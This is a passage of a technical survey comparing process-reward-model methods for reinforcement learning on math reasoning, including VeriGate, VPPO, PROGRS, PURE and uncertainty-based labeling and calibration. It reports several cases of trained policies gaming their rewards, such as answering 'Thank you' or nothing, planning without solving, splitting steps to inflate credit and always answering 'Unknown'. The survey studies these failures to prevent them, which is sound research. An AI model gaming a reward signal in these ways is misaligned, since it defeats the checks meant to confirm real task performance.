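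Averaging process and outcome rewards did worse than using outcome rewards alone when the process rewards came from a learned PRM. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this average as a baseline, with a process weight of 0.8, on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mean accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. The PRM may not be the only reason this result reverses that of Palandye and colleagues, because the models and tasks also differ. But a model can earn undeserved reward much more easily from a learned PRM than from a program that checks arithmetic against a known solution.

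### How a policy exploits summed step scores

Part of the problem is how training algorithms combine the scores. In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nine-step attempt at rotating a complex number. The first three steps planned the solution, and the other six carried it out with errors. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores, and their summed values were +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps had negative values. Training on such sums taught the policy to plan without solving the problem. The policy collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average benchmark score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

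Their remedy, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. The value of a step is the lowest score from that step onward, and any step after the worst one has a value of zero. Suppose the PRM scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7:

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | PURE's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

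Summing the step rewards gives even the bad third step a positive value, because a well-scored step follows it. If the minimum is used instead, the policy can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones.

With this change, training on PRM scores alone reached an average of 49.3% over five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. It also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But at about step 270, the policy still began to exploit the PRM by answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without accounting for the missing solution that should have followed.

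Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the training problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain because one benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 points of the mixture's five-point lead over outcome rewards alone, and Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. The mixture also led on their two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. So a small amount of reliable outcome reward seems to do much to prevent this failure when training with a PRM. The next method uses only the outcome reward whenever it provides a signal.

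### VeriGate: using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses PRM scores only when every answer in a group is wrong and outcome rewards therefore give no signal. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it leaves GRPO unchanged. When every answer is right, it treats the task as already solved, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

How often the gate opens depends on the difficulty of the tasks. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of a silent group is

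p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all the attempts succeed, and the second is the chance that they all fail. For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95^8, or about 0.66. Outcome rewards therefore give no signal in about 66% of groups on such a task, and the gate opens in nearly all of those. At p = 0.5 the probability falls to 0.8%. At p = 0.95 it is 66% again, but the gate stays closed in nearly all of these groups because every attempt is correct. Sampling more attempts helps but takes more compute, and with 16 attempts at p = 0.05 the figure is still 44%.

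All-wrong groups were common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass through the training data with ordinary GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

When the gate opens, the algorithm gives each step the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end. It then subtracts the mean of all these sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* instead normalizes the scores first and then sums them. In an example with two failed attempts and invented PRM scores, the six sums have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.59.

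| Attempt | Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +1.94 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.42 |
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.93 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.08 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.59 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.93 |

Although neither attempt reached the right answer, training strongly reinforces the opening of attempt A and discourages the endings of both attempts. The method sums PRM scores because a single score can be misleading, and the steps that follow are further evidence of whether a step was useful.

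These are still sums, and they keep some of the weakness that PURE was meant to remove. *VeriGate* includes a proof that the advantages do not change if the policy finds a style that shifts or scales all the sums in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover a style that raises every *step score* equally, because in a long solution the sum at the first step includes more of those increases than the sum at the last. The policy can also gain by adding steps. If attempt B had ten steps scoring 0.4 each, its first sum would be 4.0, more than twice the highest in attempt A. The gate limits the problem, since the sums have no effect once any attempt succeeds, but a designer should watch solution length on hard tasks.

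#### What the gate contributes

The paper's headline gains, about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, are averages of the relative changes on six benchmarks, so small improvements on hard tests count heavily. For example, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more problem out of 30 but enters the average as a 50% gain. Mean accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only method that corrects a bias in GRPO, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate on the smaller model.

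The ablations on the smaller model are more informative. This table averages the six benchmark scores for each version.

| Training | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome rewards only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores, on every task | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, behind the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, on every task | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3% |
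| Full VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of VeriGate's gain comes from the gate, which restricts step rewards to groups where every rollout is wrong. Multiplying a rollout's step scores into a single reward ruined the policy when that reward replaced the outcome reward on every task, but the same product beat GRPO when used with the gate. VeriGate's more careful step advantages added only about a point, which could be noise because the results don't include the spread between training runs. Another experiment, without the gate, added a weighted outcome reward to the step scores on every task, and no weight improved accuracy consistently.

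Some evidence also suggests that VeriGate's gated policy did not merely learn to score well on the PRM that trained it. A policy trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 from its training PRM but only 0.03 from a different one, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 from its training PRM and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. However, both policies got the final answer right less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the steps that Math-Shepherd scored higher were not yet producing more correct solutions.

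A more basic problem is that the gate opens on the hardest tasks, where the PRM is least reliable. Its scores separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH. Using a weak PRM only where no other signal is available limits the harm it can do, but doesn't make it more accurate in those cases.

### VPPO: finding the first error in a failed attempt

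Liu, Yu and colleagues ask less of the PRM. Their method, VPPO (verifiable prefix policy optimization), uses it to find the first mistake in a wrong answer and ignores the exact scores. This is an easier task to test, because annotators can mark where a solution first goes wrong, whereas nobody can say whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes numbered steps, and a program checks the final answer. Every token of a right answer has a value of 1, and the PRM does not see it.
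2. If the answer is wrong, the PRM scores the steps in order. The first one below 0.8 counts as the first error.
3. The algorithm takes the steps before that error, trims some tokens from the end and gives the remaining tokens a value of 0.5. The rest of the wrong answer has a value of 0.
4. It averages the token values within each rollout, takes the mean across the group and subtracts that mean from every token's value. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

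Suppose that in a group of four, 40% of the tokens in each wrong answer earn the 0.5, so each wrong answer averages 0.2.

| Right answers in the group | Group mean | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a sound opening | Advantage of the rest of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | none | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

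The first row shows a group that gives no signal under outcome rewards, but VPPO still learns from it. In the last row, the correct opening of the one wrong answer gets a negative advantage because most attempts scored higher. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu, Yu and colleagues set these negative advantages to zero.

This can protect a method that has not worked yet. One problem in the paper is to find the limit of (e^x − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0, which is 1. One attempt succeeded by using L'Hôpital's rule twice. Suppose a second attempt uses power series. It correctly expands e^x as 1 + x + x²/2, then gets a sign wrong in cos x and arrives at 0. An outcome reward discourages the whole attempt, including the use of series. VPPO can credit the first expansion and discourage what follows, so the policy keeps starting this way and may later finish correctly.

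Of 3,000 wrong answers from training, 88% had at least one sound step before the first error that the PRM found, and the sound opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether such openings were worth keeping. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when restarted from a sound opening. This comparison favors the openings because the model had 32 tries from each one, or up to 1,024 further tries per problem. Some of the eight successes may be due to the extra tries.

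#### How accurate the error finder has to be

On 1,700 wrong answers from ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels for the first error, the PRM found the exact step 63.2% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25.0% of cases, too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Liu, Yu and colleagues count only the late cases as harmful, because those reward a wrong step. In the early cases, some correct steps get no credit, but ordinary GRPO would not have credited them either.

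That reasoning holds for accuracy, but it also matters which correct steps the PRM rejects. If it tends to flag unfamiliar steps as errors, VPPO will protect familiar openings from the penalty for a wrong answer, but not unusual ones. The ProcessBench figures do not separate familiar steps from unfamiliar ones.

The policy also exploited a loophole when the algorithm rewarded the whole opening. It split its reasoning into many tiny steps, so content from one large, flawed step could count as several small, sound ones. To prevent this, the algorithm trims the end of the opening. Trimming as many tokens as the question contains worked best, but this choice has no obvious justification, and Liu, Yu and colleagues do not expect it to be the best everywhere.

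| Model | Outcome only (GRPO) | Weighted average | VPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

These are averages over eight benchmarks. The gains over GRPO are modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, but they appear on all three models and add only about 10% to the time per training step. The weighted average used the same kind of step scores and lost accuracy every time, so how the algorithm uses the PRM matters.

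The results with many attempts are more direct evidence of whether the policy still finds new methods. If reviewing failures narrowed the policy to a few familiar approaches, it should solve fewer problems when given 128 tries at each. All three models solved a larger share of the AIME problems in 128 tries when trained with VPPO than with GRPO, by 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points. This is encouraging but still indirect, because a policy can solve more problems without using more varied methods. With Qwen3-4B, VPPO was also slightly behind GRPO at 8 and 16 tries.

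In theory, the gains should be larger on long problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified tree of reasoning steps with H levels and few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H with outcome rewards and at most roughly in proportion to H with their reward. The proof applies only to this simplified model, and real policies do not choose blindly between branches.

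### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. Their method, PROGRS, has no gate. The PRM scores every rollout, right or wrong, and the method limits what a wrong answer can gain from its score. For a rollout with process score S, the advantage is

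A = A_outcome + λ · S, if the answer is right

A = A_outcome + λ · (S − mean S of the wrong answers), if it is wrong

In one example, the model had to maximize a ratio of sums in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM gave this tidy but wrong argument a score of 0.736. Wrong answers in that group averaged 0.643, so the attempt received a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting. The bonuses for wrong answers in any group add up to zero, so the policy can learn which failures were better than others, but it can't increase the total bonus by making its wrong answers more fluent.

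This centering raised PROGRS's MATH-500 score from 67.8% to 74.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per task. Outcome-only training with the same number of attempts scored 68.4%, slightly above PROGRS without the centering. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS was ahead on three of six benchmarks, including MATH-500, but it scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, where one outcome-only baseline scored 66.0%.

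Another part of the method could also penalize unfamiliar steps. PROGRS groups the steps in threes and lowers the score of any group in which the PRM's scores vary widely. Three steps scoring 0.7 each keep their average of 0.7, but if the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty reduces the same average to about 0.47. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues intend this to catch unstable reasoning, and removing it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 71.8%. But the scores would vary in the same way if the PRM misjudged one unfamiliar step surrounded by routine algebra.

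### Adding a correct solution instead

A designer can also handle an all-wrong group without scoring any steps. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) add a known correct solution to every group and treat it as one of the policy's own attempts, so the outcomes differ even when the policy fails every time.

They tested this on chains of simple equations about food prices. Half of the problems lacked a needed equation, so their correct answer was "Unknown". On all three models, GRPO's final accuracy was 100% on the unanswerable problems and 0% on the others, as if the policy always answered "Unknown". Such a policy produces only silent groups, because its replies to any given problem are either all right or all wrong. Adding correct solutions raised overall accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model.

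This avoids the errors of a PRM but requires a full solution to every task, which the researchers could generate automatically in this case. It also pulls the policy towards the method used in the supplied solutions, so the ceiling argument applies more strongly here than it does to step rewards.

### Correct answers that nobody reviews

The schemes differ in which rollouts the step scores can affect:

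| Scheme | Wrong answers, when some succeed | Right answers, when some fail | All answers wrong | All answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VeriGate | No | No | Yes | No |
| VPPO | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PROGRS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

VeriGate and VPPO never apply a step score to a right answer, so a right answer reached by an unusual method can't lose reward because a PRM misjudged the steps. This gives the policy a lot of freedom in how it solves problems, which is a strong argument for both schemes if the main concern is that the PRM's ability will limit the policy's.

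Both schemes also leave flawed methods uncorrected when the answer is right. The rollout that crosses out the 6s in 16/64 keeps the full advantage of a right answer if another attempt fails, and nothing discourages it if they all succeed. A policy that always replies "Unknown" is a more serious case, because it is right on the unanswerable half of the tasks without ever looking for a missing equation, and neither scheme would correct it there. The gates select tasks on which the policy appears to need help to succeed, so they miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. The penalties in *RLVP* can still catch it because they apply regardless of the outcome.

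How much this matters depends on how often right answers contain bad steps. In the outcome-trained model that Uesato and colleagues checked, about a fifth did. Reviewing right answers also helps only if the reviewer can recognize what is wrong with them. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of PURE that doubled the weight of the process rewards. At training step 361, a few long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer checker. The policy learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates. PURE did score the steps of those solutions, but its PRM failed to detect the repetition, which was absent from its training data.

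### The cost of reviewing correct answers

A designer who wants to catch the digit-crossing solution therefore has to let step scores affect right answers. One way is to remove rollouts on which the process and outcome evaluations disagree, as in PROF, a 2025 method that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare with their own. This filter is likely to remove a right answer with low step scores. That is useful if the steps are flawed, but if the PRM misjudged sound steps, the policy loses a valid example of an unusual method.

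*VeriGate*'s plots of PRM scores suggest that this could happen often. On the harder problem sets, especially DAPO-MATH, many solutions with the right answer had low scores. The plots don't show how many of those solutions were sound, and some may have reached the answer by luck. Part of the pattern may also reflect longer solutions, because the plots use the product of the step scores, which falls as steps are added. For example, a solution with 15 steps that each score 0.9 has a product of 0.21. Even so, a designer who discards solutions with right answers when they score below a fixed threshold would lose far more of them on hard problems than on easy ones, and unusual methods are most likely to be useful on hard problems.

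The accuracy results do not show whether filtering is worthwhile. PROF's published figures are lower than PROGRS's on four of five benchmarks and higher on the fifth, but they come from different training set-ups. In a test with matched numbers of attempts, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried a simpler filter that dropped rollouts with unstable step scores. It reached 63.0% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. That filter also dropped wrong answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of dropping right ones.

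PROGRS is gentler because it lowers the bonus for a doubtful right answer but keeps the answer in training. If four right answers had process scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the GRPO formula applied to those scores would give the last one an advantage of −1.73. Under PROGRS all four advantages are positive, at 0.9λ for the first three and 0.3λ for the last. The model would therefore keep using an unusual method for longer, but it would also keep using the digit-crossing for longer. Changing λ can't favor one over the other, because the PRM gave both the same score.

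## Choosing steps by confidence

A PRM might give the digit-crossing and a sound but unusual method the same low score. If its training data included many invalid cancellations but nothing like the unusual method, its score for that method is little better than a guess. If each score came with an estimate of its reliability, the training system could penalize the digit-crossing and treat the unusual method with more caution. A confidence trigger relies on this kind of estimate. Its designer has to decide whose confidence to measure and how to treat a step when confidence is low.

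### Whose confidence is low

Consider the infinite sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which equals 2. The usual solution is algebraic, but suppose a policy turns the sum into a question about coins:

| Step | What the model writes | Mean score | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The nth term is n/2^n. | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 2 | A fair coin gives its first head on toss n with probability 1/2^n. | 0.97 | 0.004 |
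| 3 | So the sum is the average number of tosses needed to get a head. | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Call it E. We always toss once, and half the time we start again, so E = 1 + E/2. | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| 5 | Therefore E = 2. | 0.98 | 0.002 |

These invented scores represent the output of an *ensemble*, a set of networks that all score the same step. The spread is the standard deviation of their scores. All five steps are sound, but the networks' scores for step 3 vary widely.

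"Low confidence" could mean three things. The policy's confidence is the probability it assigned to the words it wrote, and a policy that has often used the coin trick will write step 3 with high confidence. The PRM's confidence is in its own score, and the spread suggests that this is low for step 3. Reviewers may also disagree with each other, since one who knows some probability theory would approve step 3 and another might not. Disagreement among annotators was large even on grade-school problems in the study by Uesato and colleagues.

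Some PRMs predict the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from a given step. That chance may really be one half, so a score near 0.5 does not always mean that the PRM is unsure of the score.

### Escalating a step or withholding its reward

A training system can respond to low confidence in two opposite ways. It can send the step to a stronger reviewer or a formal checker, which is called *escalation*, or it can withhold the step reward and rely on the outcome reward.

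Suppose the system normally rejects any step with a mean score below 0.5 and deducts 0.5 from the reward. The coin solution reaches the right answer, so its reward depends on how the system treats step 3. The last column shows a flawed step with the same uncertain score that also happens to lead to the right answer.

| Treatment of the uncertain step | Reward if the step is sound | Reward if the step is flawed |
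| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the PRM's score anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who can judge it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who rejects whatever they can't follow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Withhold the step reward | 1 | 1 |

If the other three attempts in the group use familiar algebra and succeed, a reward of 0.5 gives the coin solution the advantage of −1.73 calculated earlier. Withholding the step reward leaves all four attempts with the same reward, so their advantages are zero and training doesn't discourage the method.

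Escalation gives the best result when the reviewer can judge the step, and the new label can also be used to train the PRM to recognize the method. But it costs money, and it adds nothing if the step is as unfamiliar to the reviewer as it was to the PRM. Withholding the reward costs nothing and avoids penalizing an unusual but valid method, but it also avoids penalizing a flawed step, and in both cases the PRM gets no new label to learn from. A designer can also combine the two by withholding the reward until a reliable label arrives.

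### Buying labels where the PRM is unsure

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, use escalation to reduce the cost of training a PRM. Their method, ActPRM, attaches several scoring heads to one language model. The heads start from different random values, and the training objective keeps each one close to its starting point so that they don't all become the same. For every step, the method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the heads' scores and applies two tests:

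- *Aleatoric uncertainty*: the mean is too far from both 0 and 1, so max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95.
- *Epistemic uncertainty*: the heads disagree, so σ > 0.005.

ActPRM treats the first step with a mean below 0.5 as the first error and ignores the steps after it, because correctness is hard to define once the reasoning has gone wrong. It sends the solution for labeling if any remaining step meets either test. In the coin solution, steps 1 and 2 meet neither test and step 3 meets both, so the whole solution goes to the labeler, which in this study was QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model.

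With a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched a PRM trained on the full labeled pool while using half the labels. Both scored 67.3% on ProcessBench by F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Choosing solutions at random scored 3.3 points lower at the same labeling budget, and using either test alone did worse than using both. Duan and colleagues then applied the method to more than a million unlabeled solutions and kept about 60% of them for labeling. The final PRM scored 75.0%, 0.7 points above the previous best model of its size, at an estimated 20% of that model's labeling cost.

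Uncertainty is useful for choosing which labels to collect, but less useful for picking out a few steps, since more than half of the solutions counted as uncertain. The study trained only the PRM, so it doesn't show how a policy trained with that PRM would develop.

Choosing by token probabilities takes less compute, because the policy produces them anyway. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) uses them to choose the solutions the policy was least confident about. It selects separately from right and wrong answers, so some of the labels go to right answers.

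#### An earlier method: convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues had already reduced the number of labels needed in 2023. They looked for solutions that their best PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, rather than for uncertain steps. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labeling them was likely to provide useful training data.

In a small-scale test, Lightman and colleagues used a selector PRM to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong answers and the rest with the most convincing remaining solutions, right or wrong. Their large PRM again supplied the labels. They estimated from the slopes of fitted lines that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions uniformly. They also tried retraining the selector as new labels arrived, but the process became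 unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better.

ActPRM could miss many convincing wrong answers, because neither of its tests is met if every head scores every step of a wrong solution close to 1. Lightman and colleagues could find such mistakes because they compared the PRM's scores with the final answer.

### PRMs that report how reliable a score is

An ensemble measures reliability by comparing several scores. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one PRM to predict reliability directly. They start with Monte Carlo estimation, a common way to label steps without people. A model completes the solution N times from the end of a step, and the labeling system counts the K completions that reach the right answer. Standard training treats K/N as the correct score for the step, although another N completions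 could easily give a different number.

Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. The mean μ serves as the usual step score. The concentration κ controls how tightly the curve gathers around the mean. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For a step with a score of 0.5, σ is 0.05 when κ is 99 and 0.25 when κ is 3. The value of σ can therefore show whether the PRM's 0.5 is a confident estimate of a one-in-two chance or a guess.

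BetaPRM learns κ by assigning a probability to the count K and taking the negative logarithm of that probability as its loss. Suppose μ is 0.5 and N is 16:

| Concentration | Probability of K = 8 | Loss | Probability of K = 2 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 0.196 | 1.63 | 0.002 | 6.30 |
| κ = 2 | 0.059 | 2.83 | 0.059 | 2.83 |

High concentration lowers the loss when the count agrees with the score and raises it sharply when it doesn't. Li and colleagues also add a weighted penalty, |μ − K/N| · κ, which discourages high concentration when the score is far from the observed ratio.

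They tested BetaPRM on choosing among finished answers, with four base models and four benchmarks that combine text and images. On one base model, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.37 points over a standard PRM. They also used σ to decide when to stop generating candidates and which partial solutions to continue. This improved accuracy and used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 candidates. They did not train a policy with these scores.

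#### FreePRM's buffer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, give the PRM a third option besides right and wrong. FreePRM uses no step labels. It marks every step of a solution as right if the final answer is right, and as wrong otherwise. Many of these marks are false, so the PRM divides its prediction for each step among three probabilities, right (p_r), wrong (p_w) and *buffer* (p_b), which add up to 1. For a step marked right, the loss is

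−log(p_r + β · p_b)

where β is 1 with probability p_b and 0 otherwise. For a step marked wrong, p_w replaces p_r. Say the PRM gives the flawed step in the digit-crossing solution p_r = 0.1, p_w = 0.2 and p_b = 0.7. The solution has a right answer, so the step is falsely marked right. If β is 1, the loss is only −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the false mark has little effect. If β is 0, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

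The random β is meant to stop the PRM from putting all its probability in the buffer and learning nothing. Sun and colleagues offer a proof that it does, but the proof appears to have a sign reversed. The expected loss in their derivation falls to zero as the buffer approaches 1, so minimizing it would push the buffer towards 1. Their ablation gives better support, since the random β raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 28.5% to 34.3%. Also giving the last step more weight and no buffer raised it much further, to 49.1%.

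Trained on all the data, FreePRM scored 53.0%. A PRM with the same base model and automatically generated step labels scored 28.9%, and one with human labels scored 56.5%. But on the Olympiad problems, FreePRM found the first error in only 27.4% of the flawed solutions. At choosing among finished answers, it roughly matched PRMs trained on step labels. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a high buffer probability identifies steps that the PRM misjudges, which a designer would need to know before using that probability as a trigger.

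### Uncertain scores during reinforcement learning

Several methods from 2026 do use uncertainty while training a policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) scores whole responses, but its formula would also work for steps. A reward model gives each response a range of plausible rewards, and the method treats the width of the range as noise. It then multiplies the GRPO advantage by

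signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the signal variance is 0.04, a response with a noise variance of 0.01 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 0.36 keeps 10%.

When the other attempts all succeed, multiplying the coin solution's advantage by 0.1 after GRPO's normalization changes it from −1.73 to −0.17. Reducing the penalty before normalization would not help, because normalization would restore the full −1.73.

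*AdaStep* (2026) addresses unreliable credit for single steps in agent training. It builds on GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts. GiGPO scores an action partly by what happened later, so luck can distort the score. In one example, the same correct action received an advantage of 3.33 in a short rollout and −1.51 in a longer one. AdaStep limits how far the step-level signal can change the advantage, which brought these values to 1.07 and 0.35. In this comparison, the step signal comes from the rollouts' own results rather than from a PRM.

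Shrinking an uncertain reward towards zero is different from subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble disagrees or when simulated human raters disagree. This makes it harder for a policy to exploit a reward that only looks high, but it would also penalize unfamiliar methods. In the coin solution, subtracting one standard deviation would reduce the score of step 3 from 0.40 to 0.09, even though nobody has found an error in it. Li and colleagues also subtract uncertainty, but they do so when ranking finished answers, where a cautious choice doesn't affect which methods the policy tries next.

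The policy's own uncertainty can also determine where to add reward. *SELAUR* (2026) raises the rewards of uncertain steps in failed rollouts to encourage the agent to explore there again, but keeps them below the reward for success. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) trains a student model with the help of a teacher and adds a confidence-based reward only where the student is unsure of its next word. When the student's probability for a word is already close to 1, the extra reward has almost no effect on training, so leaving it out saves computation.

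Policy confidence is therefore a reasonable way to save effort but a poor way to find errors. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural problem of reinforcement learning on outcome rewards. If so, a trigger based on the policy's uncertainty would fire less often as training went on, even on steps that were still wrong.

| Method | Source of uncertainty | What happens when it is high | Where the method applies |
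| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues | PRM ensemble | A labeler judges the solution | PRM training |
| Li and colleagues | PRM's concentration | Lower rank, more sampling | Answer selection |
| Sun and colleagues | PRM's buffer probability | A doubtful label counts less | PRM training |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | Range of plausible rewards | Advantage shrinks | Policy training, whole responses |
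| *AdaStep* | Luck in later steps | Step signal counts less | Policy training, agent steps |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* | Ensemble and simulated raters | Score falls | Policy training, actions |
| *SELAUR* | Policy | Reward rises after a failure | Policy training, agent steps |
| *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* | Policy | An extra reward applies | Policy training, single words |

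None of these methods withholds a PRM's step score during policy training when the PRM is unsure of it. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues had some of what this requires, because PROGRS uses a PRM trained to predict quantiles, which can express a range, but they use only the median as the step score. The case for withholding uncertain scores during training therefore rests mostly on the argument about unfamiliar methods.

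### When the PRM is confident and wrong

Suppose the PRM had scored step 3 of the coin solution at 0.02, with a spread of 0.001. The step would meet neither of ActPRM's tests, so no reviewer would see it, and a scheme that withholds uncertain rewards would apply the full penalty. A confidence trigger can't catch mistakes that the PRM makes with high confidence.

How common these mistakes are depends partly on *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual success rates. If a PRM is well calibrated, the policy reaches the right answer from about 80% of the steps that score 0.8. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of a leading open PRM by completing partial solutions many times and comparing the success rates with the scores. The table shows the average gap (expected calibration error) for two policies, before and after they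 retrained the PRM's output layer.

| Policy | MATH-500, before | AIME, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 | 0.086 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 | 0.086 | 0.069 |

The PRM's scores were much too high on the harder AIME problems, which were unlike its training data. Park and colleagues used the scores as a measure of confidence to choose how many attempts to generate for each problem, up to 64. Qwen-2.5-7B solved about 9% of AIME problems per attempt, but the inflated scores led to an average of only 1.2 attempts per problem. After calibration, the average was 58.

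Their correction predicts several quantiles of the success rate instead of a single number, using 500 calibration problems. Simpler methods that rescale all the scores in the same way typically failed on AIME. The table may still overstate the improvement, because a PRM can reduce its average gap just by predicting low success on every hard problem. On a measure that gives each range of scores equal weight, the error for Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 0.389 to 0.283. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) instead uses conditional optimal transport and reports substantial gains for PRMs that already rank solutions reliably. Calibration is therefore unlikely to fix a PRM that ranks sound but unfamiliar steps below flawed but familiar ones.

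Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now being scored:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The term r − q₁ is the PRM's prediction error, and q₁ − q₂ comes from the change of policy. If the labeling policy succeeds from a step 80% of the time and the current policy succeeds 30% of the time, a perfectly trained PRM scores the step 0.5 too high. The members of an ensemble all learn from the same labels, so they can all make the same error. The term q₁ − q₂ changes as reinforcement learning updates the policy.

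Qiao and colleagues also tested BetaPRM and found that its scores were no better calibrated than those of a standard PRM. The average calibration gap was 0.286 for BetaPRM and 0.257 for the standard PRM, although BetaPRM still chose better answers. The comparison did not test the concentration, κ, which might still identify the least reliable scores. Their own model reduced the gap to 0.186, partly by giving more weight to the ensemble members with the lowest scores. They evaluated it only on answer selection. If it were used as a training reward, this weighting could penalize unfamiliar steps, as an uncertainty penalty could.

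#### Wrong labels that look certain

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can be confident that a step leads to the correct answer even when the step is invalid. For step 1 of the digit-crossing solution, 16 out of 16 continuations might reach the correct answer. BetaPRM would then correctly learn a high score and a high concentration, but these wouldn't help a designer who wants to penalize invalid reasoning.

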